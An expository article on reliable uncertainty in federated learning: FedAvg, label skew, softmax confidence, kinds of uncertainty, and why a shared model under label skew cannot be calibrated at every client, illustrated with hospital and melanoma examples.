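# Reliable Uncertainty in Federated Learning: Calibration, Unfamiliar Inputs and Adversarial Inputs

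## Federated learning and the confidence a model states

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on raw data that stay with many separate holders. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which several parties, called clients, solve a learning problem together under the coordination of a central server. The clients send only updates meant for immediate aggregation. A client can be a phone or an organisation. Training on phones, as Google does for its Gboard keyboard, draws on very large populations, and a given phone will probably take part only once. Collaborations between organisations such as hospitals typically have 2 to 100 clients, each of which can join every round of training.

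Many of these models are classifiers. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, a classifier gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and a doctor has to decide what to do with a result such as "melanoma, 0.91". Chu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*, argue that people should rely on such a prediction only when it is likely to be correct, and otherwise use an alternative, such as a human decision. This works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that about 91% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.91 are correct.

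### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it along with the term "federated learning". The server starts with a neural network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random, and then repeats the following round hundreds or thousands of times:

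1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each selected client trains the network on its own data by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error changes with each weight, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It goes through its whole dataset a fixed number of times.
3. The client sends the changed weights back. The examples themselves never leave.
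4. The server averages the returned weights in proportion to the clients' numbers of training examples. The average is the starting point of the next round.

Step 4 in symbols, with n_k for the number of examples at client k and n for the total:

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

(The published pseudo-code writes this sum over all clients. Only the sampled ones return weights, so n has to be the total over the sampled clients if the shares are to add up to one.)

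Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images return the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the same weight. The server computes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The result is much closer to the largest hospital's value than to the smallest's because each value counts in proportion to the hospital's number of images.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the averaged network had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every client begins from the server's copy in step 1.

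Model updates can reveal private information even when the data stay on the client's device. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for a simple text model, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Two techniques address this at the aggregation step. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages, so the server can compute the average without reading what any one client sent. Differential privacy limits what the result itself can reveal. The system clips each update to a maximum size and adds enough random noise that one person's or one client's data barely change the output, although the noise also reduces accuracy to some extent.

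### Clients whose data differ

In an ordinary data centre, an engineer can shuffle the examples so that every machine gets a similar mix. This isn't possible in federated learning, where the clients' data differ in ways that reflect who and where they are. Researchers call this heterogeneity, and describe the data as non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues list several kinds. The inputs can differ between clients, as handwriting does in stroke width and slant. The same label can go with different-looking inputs, or the same input with different labels. Some clients also hold far more data than others.

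Most experiments simulate label skew, in which clients differ in how common each class is but each class looks the same everywhere. For example, melanomas are more common at a cancer centre than at a village practice, but they look the same at both. Label skew changes the correct probability for a given input. Suppose a photograph shows features that are twice as common among melanomas as among harmless moles. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lesion is a melanoma is 0.67 at a clinic where half of the lesions are melanomas, and 0.18 at a clinic where one in ten are.

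FedAvg produces a single global model for all clients. Personalisation gives each client its own model, most simply by training the finished global model a little further on the client's own data. Avent and colleagues give the extreme case in which each client holds only one class. A good global model may then be very difficult to train, yet each client needs only a model that always predicts that client's class. Such a model is wrong on every input from another class. *Dirichlet-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Personalized Federated Learning with Improved Posterior Networks* (Kotelevskii, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a personalised model may do worse than the global one on inputs untypical of its client.

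Researchers rarely have access to real federations, so they divide a public dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 shards and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients held images of only two digits. With one setting of the algorithm, a network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on this split.

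Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced the all-or-nothing split with one whose skew can be adjusted. They drew each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter α sets the skew, from a single class per client as α approaches zero to the same mix for every client as α grows without limit. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the skew increased, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data. Accuracy stayed above 75% when the server used momentum, a running accumulation of past updates.

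The Dirichlet split is still common practice, and α = 0.5 is a popular choice, used in both *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026). A smaller α means more skew under any one formula, but papers use different formulas, so their values are not comparable without checking which one was used. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class shares, so with ten equally common classes an α of 0.5 gives each class a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives each class the full 0.5. Two images drawn at random from the same client belong to the same class about 70% of the time under the first formula and 25% under the second, compared with 10% with no skew. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses another variant, which divides each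 class among the clients, so that the clients' sizes vary too, and it goes down to α = 0.001.

Real federations probably mix all the kinds of heterogeneity, as Avent and colleagues note, so a result obtained under pure label skew may not hold for hospitals whose scanners differ.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

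p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them add up to one. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe the two common ways of reading uncertainty off the result. One uses the highest probability in the list, which is the model's confidence. The other is the predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the whole list is:

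H = −Σ_i p_i · ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, the maximum is ln 10, about 2.30.

Suppose the top logit is 4.51 higher than the other nine, which are all equal. Since exp(4.51) is about 91, the top class gets a probability of 91 / (91 + 9) = 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The entropy is 0.91 × 0.094 + 9 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.50. If all ten logits are equal, every class gets 0.10 and the entropy is at its maximum.

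| Prediction over ten classes | Confidence | Predictive entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91 on one class, 0.01 on each other | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 on every class | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 on each of two classes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 1.79 |

The last two rows show why people use entropy as well as confidence. Confidence is the same in both rows, but two diagnoses remain possible in one and all ten in the other.

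The confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, and nothing in the formula ties the size of those gaps to how often the classifier is right. Doubling every logit in the sharp example raises the confidence from 0.91 to 0.999 without changing the predicted class. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions, including the same mistakes, with very different confidence.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

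A doctor would want to know why a classifier's prediction is uncertain, as well as how uncertain it is. Uncertainty is usually called aleatoric if it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic if it comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty to both. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing can settle the result in advance. In machine learning, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty usually refers to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training,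 which more training data would reduce.

For the skin classifier, an ambiguous photograph is one of a lesion whose appearance fits two diagnoses equally well. Half the patients with lesions that look like this have a harmless mole, and the other half have an early melanoma. A million more photographs would not help, because the picture does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart. By contrast, a photograph of a tropical infection that none of the participating hospitals has ever recorded may be unambiguous. A specialist would recognize the infection at once, but the classifier was trained on nothing like it.

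"Irreducible" is relative to the information available, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a second measurement can cleanly separate two classes that overlap on the first. In the mole example, a biopsy provides that second measurement.

Softmax output alone does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. This is clearest when several networks trained on the same data are compared. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard decomposition, in which the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions (the aleatoric part, for familiar inputs) plus a term for how much the networks disagree (the epistemic part). For example, two networks might have to choose between "mole" and "melanoma". On the ambiguous mole, both give each diagnosis a probability of 0.5. On the unknown infection, one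 gives "mole" a probability of 1 and the other gives "melanoma" a probability of 1. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each diagnosis in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69, but that entropy comes entirely from ambiguity in the first case and entirely from disagreement in the second. Someone with only one of the networks cannot see the disagreement, and on the infection sees a single diagnosis with a confidence of 1.

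Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, then showed them pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. For the clothing it took arbitrary values, and the same unfamiliar input could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers going back to 2016.

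Warnings about softmax confidence can be overdone. Pearce and colleagues point out that it detects unfamiliar images fairly well on the usual benchmarks. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. This is compatible with the warnings because, as Pearce and colleagues say, they used standard datasets with little ambiguity, where high entropy has few causes other than unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues name medical diagnosis among the fields full of noisy and ambiguous data. High entropy there could come from ambiguity or unfamiliarity, so it doesn't show whether the patient needs a biopsy or a different specialist.

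### Two demands on a federated model

A model's stated confidence is trustworthy if it meets two conditions. On familiar inputs, it should match how often the model is correct. In an example from Chu and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This property is called calibration. On unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, the model's uncertainty should be high. In a federation, an unfamiliar input may be new to one client or to all of them. Manipulated inputs, usually called adversarial, are ones that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make the model err. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier correctly marked as negative, but marked as positive after a single "this" was changed to "that".

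A model can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. If the skin classifier is right on 91% of the moles and melanomas to which it assigns a confidence of 0.91, it passes a calibration test on such images. It may still assign a confidence of 0.99 when shown the tropical infection, and the test would not detect this because it includes no photographs of the infection.

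## What it means for a federated model to be calibrated

A full definition of calibration must specify which of a model's predicted probabilities should match the observed frequencies, and on which population. The population is usually obvious when one party owns all the data, but a federation has one population for each client and another for all clients pooled together. A model can be calibrated on the pooled population without being calibrated for any individual client.

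### Which probabilities have to match

The most common definition covers only the class that the model predicts. Write ŷ for that class, Y for the true class and c for the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for every value of c that occurs,

P(Y = ŷ | confidence = c) = c

The left side is the share of correct predictions among all cases with confidence c. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, call this property confidence calibration, and Chu and colleagues use the same definition for federated models.

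Confidence calibration can be of little use to an individual patient. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, both with confidence 0.6. Its predictions of disease 1 are right 20% of the time, and its predictions of disease 2 are always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the model is confidence-calibrated, although 0.6 is far from the accuracy for either group. A patient wants to know how often people who were given the same prediction with the same confidence turn out to have that disease. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class.

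The problem also occurs in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy was very close to average confidence. But within that group, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was often two to three times as large when they computed it separately for each predicted class.

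Classwise calibration covers every class, including those the model does not predict. Write p_i for the probability that the model gives to class i. For every class i and every value q,

P(Y = i | p_i = q) = q

The difference between confidence calibration and classwise calibration matters to a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the predicted probability of melanoma exceeds 0.10. For most of those patients the predicted class will be "mole", and confidence calibration does not guarantee that their melanoma probabilities are calibrated. Kull and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and corrected its overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. A statistical test at the 1% level then did not reject confidence calibration, but it clearly rejected classwise calibration. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction at every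 level, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction, so a single number could not correct both.

Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. If p is the list that the model gives and q a particular list, then for every class i

P(Y = i | p = q) = q_i

A model can be classwise calibrated without meeting this condition. The table shows an invented classifier that distinguishes melanomas, keratoses (harmless scaly growths) and moles. Its cases fall into four groups of equal size.

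| Stated probabilities (melanoma, keratosis, mole) | Actual frequencies (melanoma, keratosis, mole) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Among all patients with a stated melanoma probability of 0.2, the actual frequency is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2. The same check works for all the other numbers in the left column. But a doctor who reads the whole list can tell the groups apart, and the patients in the top row have a 30% risk of melanoma, not the stated 20%.

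Full calibration implies all the weaker versions. Gupta and Ramdas note that full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or even verify with as few as four or five classes. Checking it requires grouping cases by their whole list of probabilities, which leaves very few cases in most groups. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) argue in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* that the classwise version is the better standard for federated models with many classes.

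### A calibrated model can be useless

At a village practice where one lesion in ten is a melanoma, a model could assign every photograph a melanoma probability of 0.10, the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). The model would be fully calibrated, because it always predicts "not melanoma" with a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, even though it ignores the photograph. Kull and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of every calibration measure, and Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that calibration alone cannot distinguish such a model from the best possible one.

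Suppose that another model gives a melanoma probability of 0.55 for a tenth of the patients and 0.05 for the rest, and that both figures are correct. This model is also calibrated, but it is useful to a doctor, who can find 55% of all the melanomas by taking biopsies only from the tenth with the higher figure. The two models have almost the same accuracy, 90% for the one that ignores the photograph and 91% for the informative one. Their Brier scores differ more. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and it is 0.090 for the uninformative model and 0.068 for the informative one. As Kull and colleagues explain, scores of this type split into a part for miscalibration and a part for how well the model separates the cases. Both models are calibrated, so the whole difference in their Brier scores comes from how well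 they separate the cases.

A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared a 110-layer ResNet with an older 5-layer network, LeNet, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

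### The other use of the word in federated learning

Some papers on federated learning use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting the classifier so that it makes fewer mistakes. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the clients' networks layer by layer and found that the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, differed most between clients. They then retrained only this layer of a FedAvg-trained network, using the data of all the clients. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7%.

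A real federation cannot pool its data like this, so in the version that Luo and colleagues propose for actual use, each client sends the server the mean and covariance of its features for each class. The server draws artificial features from normal distributions with those means and covariances and retrains the last layer on them. Luo and colleagues call this classifier calibration, but it doesn't compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. Maddock and colleagues observe that Luo and colleagues did not measure the calibration error of the resulting models.

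*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) changes the training at each client instead. Its method, FedLC, subtracts an amount from each logit during training, with larger amounts for classes that are rare at that client. The network has to compensate by giving rare classes higher scores. The method is derived from the aim of counting errors on every class equally, however rare the class is. The ideal score for a class is then its probability given the input divided by its frequency at the client.

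That aim conflicts with calibration. A calibrated probability of melanoma has to be lower where melanomas are rare, but FedLC deliberately removes the effect of class frequencies. If it fully achieved its aim at the village practice, its melanoma probabilities would be right for a population with as many melanomas as moles. Those probabilities may well be good for choosing a class, but a doctor could not read them as risks. Chu and colleagues warn readers that "calibration" is used in both senses, as do Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *FedCal*.

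### Calibration at a client and on the pool

Peng and colleagues define calibration error separately for each client and for the federation. At client k, the local calibration error is

CE_k = √( E_k[ ( P_k(Y = ŷ | c) − c )² ] )

Here P_k and E_k are the probability and the average over cases from client k, and c is the confidence. The formula squares the gap between the model's confidence in each case and its accuracy at that confidence, averages the squares and takes the square root. The global calibration error is the same quantity computed over all clients' cases pooled together, so clients with more cases count for more. Test sets are finite, so researchers estimate these errors by sorting cases into bins of similar confidence.

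Suppose that one model is perfectly calibrated at every client. Take all the cases in the pool with confidence c, and write w_k(c) for the share of them that comes from client k. Then

P(Y = ŷ | c) = Σ_k w_k(c) · P_k(Y = ŷ | c) = Σ_k w_k(c) · c = c

The first equality splits the pool by client. The second uses calibration at each client, and the third holds because the shares add up to one. So the model is also calibrated on the pool.

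The proof allows the shares to vary with the level of confidence, as they would if one hospital supplied most of the difficult cases. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, state the result for any mixture of the original populations, so the pool stays calibrated if one hospital doubles in size or leaves the federation. The same steps work for classwise and full calibration, and for personalised models if each case gets its confidence from its own client's model. The proof gives no guarantee for a new hospital whose patients differ from those of all the others.

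The converse is false, as two hospitals with equal numbers of patients are enough to show. The model states a confidence of 0.80 for every case. It is right 95% of the time at hospital A and 65% of the time at hospital B. Over the pool, it is right in

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80

of cases. The global calibration error is zero, and the local calibration error is 0.15 at each hospital. Underconfidence at A cancels overconfidence at B, much as the two diseases cancel in Gupta and Ramdas's example. For the same reason, the pooled expected calibration error (pooled ECE), computed after merging the hospitals' test predictions, would be zero, while a measure that takes the gaps within each client first would be 0.15.

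Unlike local calibration, calibration on the pool also depends on the mix of clients. If hospital A grows to three times the size of B, the same model is right 87.5% of the time on the pool, so its confidence of 0.80 is no longer calibrated there, even though its accuracy at each hospital is unchanged. A correction shared by both hospitals cannot calibrate the model at both. Whatever number replaces 0.80, the gaps between confidence and accuracy at the two hospitals add up to at least 0.30, because the model's accuracy differs by that much between them.

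Wald and colleagues use a similar pair of hospitals, where patients given a 0.9 probability of illness are ill 85% of the time at one and 95% of the time at the other. They take this difference as a sign that the model may rely on something that doesn't carry over between hospitals, such as technicians' marks on X-rays. They also prove that if each output corresponds to the same actual rate of illness at every hospital, even if that rate differs from the output, some common correction calibrates the model at all of them without increasing its squared error at any. Hospitals A and B don't meet this condition because an output of 0.80 corresponds to a different rate at each.

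Gopalan and Hu describe the same weakness for groups of patients. A model of disease risk may be calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for a small group with a particular medical history. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within each group in a chosen collection. Calibration at every client is multicalibration with the clients as the groups.

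### What hospital B loses

Calibration is useful for decisions because it lets people treat a stated probability as if it were the true one. Gopalan and Hu explain this with a weather forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting wet without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the true probability of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so the umbrella is worth carrying when p is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than apply the same rule to the forecast probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) uses the name "no surprises" for a related guarantee that the average loss people calculate from the predictions equals the average loss they actually suffer, whatever their loss function is.

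The guarantee holds over the population on which the model is calibrated. Suppose that at the two hospitals, acting on a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1, while a human review incurs a loss of 0.25 and always finds the right answer. The model's predicted chance of error is 0.20, which is less than 0.25, so both hospitals skip the review.

| | Stated error | Actual error | Cost per case without review | Cost per case with review |
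| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Hospital B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Pool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Skipping the review is right for hospital A but wrong for hospital B, where the average loss is 0.35 per case instead of the 0.25 it would be with review. The difference of 0.10 is equivalent to 100 errors for every 1,000 patients. This can't be seen in the pooled results, because the average loss across the two hospitals is exactly the expected 0.20.

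The general argument for local calibration runs as follows:

1. A user who wants to keep costs down relies on the model when the stated chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, is lower than the cost of review.
2. The costs that matter to the user come from the user's own cases.
3. This rule gives the lowest cost, whatever review costs, only if the stated chance of error equals the frequency of errors among the user's own cases.
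4. Calibration on the pool doesn't guarantee that equality at any particular client.

So a user who acts on a model's confidence needs it to be calibrated locally, and evidence of global calibration is not a substitute.

Premise 3 is the most demanding step. If a review costs 0.40, both hospitals are right to skip it, and the miscalibration does no harm. It harms hospital B only when a review costs between 0.20 and 0.35, and hospital A only when a review costs between 0.05 and 0.20. At a cost of 0.10, for example, hospital A would pay for reviews to prevent errors that cost it only 0.05 per case. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a weaker property, decision calibration, which only requires predictions to give the right average losses for a chosen set of decision problems. That would be enough if the costs of every client's decisions were known. In most federations they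 probably are not, and costs change, so exact local calibration is the safer goal.

Premise 2 fails for somebody who pays for both hospitals, such as a national insurer. The insurer's average cost is 0.20, as it expected, but local information would let it lower the average to 0.15 by skipping the review at A and paying for it at B.

The same argument applies to groups within a client, such as the wards of a hospital. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* warns that guarantees of this kind concern average losses over a population, not individual decisions, and a model that is calibrated at hospital B could still be miscalibrated on one of its wards. The amount of data limits how far the argument can be taken, since smaller groups have fewer cases to check against. The client is a natural place to start because the labelled data and the decisions are already there.

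### Is a good ranking enough?

A sceptic could reply that hospitals need only a correct ranking of cases, not correct probabilities. If the model gives lower confidence to the cases it is more likely to get wrong, a hospital can send those with the lowest confidence for review.

This works when the number of reviews is fixed. If a specialist has time for 20 cases a day, the hospital should send the 20 least confident ones, whether the model's stated confidence in them is 0.70 or 0.50. But when the hospital has to decide how many reviews to pay for, the order isn't enough. Suppose a model sorts cases into three equal groups with stated errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the actual errors are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The model ranks the groups correctly, but if a review costs 0.25, every stated error is below that cost, so the hospital reviews nothing. It then pays an average of 0.30 per case,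 although reviewing the two riskier groups would reduce this to 0.20.

Ranking cases well within each hospital also doesn't ensure that they are ranked well across hospitals. If A and B share a specialist, a case from A and a case from B that both have a confidence of 0.80 rank equally, although the case from B is seven times as likely to be wrong. The objection is right that calibration alone isn't enough, since the model that always outputs the base rate is calibrated but can't rank cases. But a model that ranks cases well still needs to be calibrated.

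### Can each client recalibrate alone?

Another reply is that local calibration matters but can be left to the clients. Hospital B can compare the model's predictions with its own confirmed diagnoses, find that a predicted probability of 0.80 corresponds to an observed frequency of 0.65 there, and adjust the prediction accordingly. Peng and colleagues agree that local calibration is relatively easy, because a client has access to its own data and can use established methods such as temperature scaling.

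For a large hospital, this is a strong point. It is weaker for a client with few labelled cases. To tell an error rate of 0.35 from the break-even rate of 0.25 with reasonable certainty, a client needs a margin of about two standard errors, which takes roughly 90 confirmed diagnoses:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 90) ≈ 0.05

That figure applies to a model with one level of confidence. If the model has ten levels and the client estimates each separately, the client needs about 900 examples. A village practice may take years to collect them, and a hospital that has just joined the federation has none.

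Small, skewed local datasets also lead to corrections that don't work on other data. Maddock and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with strong label skew among 100 clients. Each client then recalibrated the model on its own data by replacing predicted probabilities with locally observed frequencies. The recalibrated models became much more accurate on the clients' own training data and much less accurate on the global test data. This may not matter to a client whose mix of patients never changes, but it is a problem for one that starts to see classes that used to be rare or absent there.

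Hospital B also needs a reason to check, and it won't get one if the federation reports only that its model is calibrated on the pooled data.

### The limit under label skew

Label skew rules out a single model that is calibrated at every client, except in trivial cases. In Peng and colleagues' notation, where x is the input and y is the class, label skew means that P_k(y) differs between clients but P(x | y) does not.

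Consider a yes/no event such as melanoma. One shared model assigns each photograph a score s, which it states as the probability of melanoma. The score depends only on the photograph, and melanomas look the same everywhere, so a given score is equally common among melanomas at every client. The same goes for moles. The ratio of these two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio, is therefore the same at every client too:

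L(s) = P(s | melanoma) / P(s | mole)

Write π_k for the prevalence of melanoma at client k, meaning the share of its cases that are melanomas. Bayes' rule in terms of odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence) gives

odds of melanoma at client k, given s = L(s) × π_k / (1 − π_k)

For example, suppose a model marks 80% of melanomas and 20% of moles as suspicious. The likelihood ratio of the mark is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. At a cancer centre with a prevalence of 0.5, the odds of melanoma are 1 before the photograph and 4 after the mark, which is a probability of 0.80. At the village practice with a prevalence of 0.1, the odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 0.31. Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 1,000 people at the village practice, 100 have a melanoma and 900 have moles. The model marks 80 of the melanomas and 180 of the moles, so 80 of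 the 260 people with a mark, or 31%, have a melanoma.

For the score to be calibrated at two clients, the odds that it states have to equal the actual odds at both:

s / (1 − s) = L(s) × π_1 / (1 − π_1) = L(s) × π_2 / (1 − π_2)

If the prevalences differ and neither is 0 or 1, the two right-hand sides can be equal only when L(s) is zero or infinite. If it is zero, the score never occurs among melanomas, so s must be 0. If it is infinite, the score never occurs among moles, so s must be 1. A shared score can therefore be calibrated at both clients only if it is always 0 or 1 and never wrong. More data or better training helps only if it makes the model perfect. The lower bound on global calibration error that Peng and colleagues derive is different because it comes from the way federated training works.

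Confidence calibration, a weaker notion, is not subject to the limit, which is a reason to distrust it in federations. Suppose that the same model outputs "melanoma, 0.80" for marked photographs and "mole, 0.80" for the others. It correctly classifies 80% of melanomas and 80% of moles, so its accuracy is 80% at every client, whatever the prevalence, and it is confidence-calibrated at both the cancer centre and the village practice. Yet at the village practice "melanoma, 0.80" is right 31% of the time and "mole, 0.80" is right 97% of the time. A classwise check would detect this, which supports Maddock and colleagues' preference for the classwise version.

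The limit depends on which definition of label skew applies. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* defines it with P(y | x), rather than P(x | y), the same at every client. The correct probability for a given input is then the same everywhere, so a model that outputs that probability is calibrated at every client. This definition fits when smoking is one of the model's inputs and one hospital has more lung cancer only because it has more smokers. It doesn't fit melanomas that look the same everywhere but are more common in some places.

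In their causal model, Wald and colleagues also assume that the hospital has no direct effect on the illness. Under that assumption, a difference in calibration between hospitals can indicate that the predictive model relies on an unreliable feature. Under label skew as Peng and colleagues define it, the same difference appears even when the model uses only sound features, so it is not evidence that the model relies on technicians' marks.

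### The link to fairness between groups

The same obstacle is well known from debates about risk scores for people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, wrote in the wake of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics objected that its errors fell differently on black and white defendants, and defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions on a score used for two groups:

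- (A) The score is calibrated within each group.
- (B) People without the property in question have the same average score in both groups.
- (C) People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The main step is short. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y that of people with it. By (B) and (C), these are the same in both groups. By (A), the average score in a group equals its base rate π, so

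(1 − π) · x + π · y = π

Each group gives one such equation, which describes a line in x and y. If the base rates differ, the two lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everybody without the property gets a score of 0 and everybody with it gets 1.

In a federation with pure label skew, a shared score meets (B) and (C) automatically, because the scores within each class have the same distribution at every client. By the theorem, (A), calibration at each client, must then fail unless the prediction is perfect or the prevalences are equal, which also follows from likelihood ratios. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the prevalences must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. A federation whose clients have very different prevalences therefore can't avoid the problem by accepting small violations of the conditions.

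The theorem also shows that calibration at each client can violate condition (C). Suppose the cancer centre and the village practice each use the correct local probabilities. Marked photographs get 0.80 at the centre and 0.31 at the practice, and unmarked ones get 0.20 and 0.03. Condition (C) then fails by a wide margin, because people with a melanoma receive an average score of 0.68 at the centre and 0.25 at the practice, even though the melanomas look exactly alike at both.

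### One standard or one for each client

Peng and colleagues argue that a federation needs global as well as local calibration. In their example, one hospital's specialised model assigns a high probability of cancer and the hospital treats aggressively, while another hospital's general model assigns a lower probability and that hospital treats conservatively. They argue that calibrating to a common standard makes risk assessments comparable across the federation and reduces the chance of inequitable recommendations, especially when new clients join with different kinds of patients.

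A common standard is useful when nobody knows which client's population a case belongs to. For example, if the federation runs an online service that receives photographs from anywhere in its area, the pooled population is the best one to calibrate on. A new client with no labelled cases also has little else to start from.

A single global probability is hard to justify for a doctor at a known client. If the cancer centre and the village practice have equally many patients, 63% of the marked photographs in the pool show melanomas. A globally calibrated model would therefore state 0.63, which is too low for the centre, where the figure should be 0.80, and too high for the practice, where it should be 0.31. A village doctor who operated whenever the model rated melanoma more likely than not would operate on every marked patient, and 69% of them would have harmless moles. Kleinberg and colleagues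 similarly argue that if the same score means different probabilities in two groups, the people who use it have a clear incentive to treat the groups differently. The common score then makes the risk assessments look comparable when they are not.

Client-specific confidence is hard to interpret when patients move between clients. If a village patient goes straight to the cancer centre, the probability for the same photograph rises from 0.31 to 0.80, though the lesion has not changed. Calibration can't determine which figure to use. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecast can put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each averages over a different set of days. The choice for this patient depends on whether people who arrive this way resemble the centre's usual patients. They probably do not if most of the usual patients were referred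 by a doctor who already suspected cancer.

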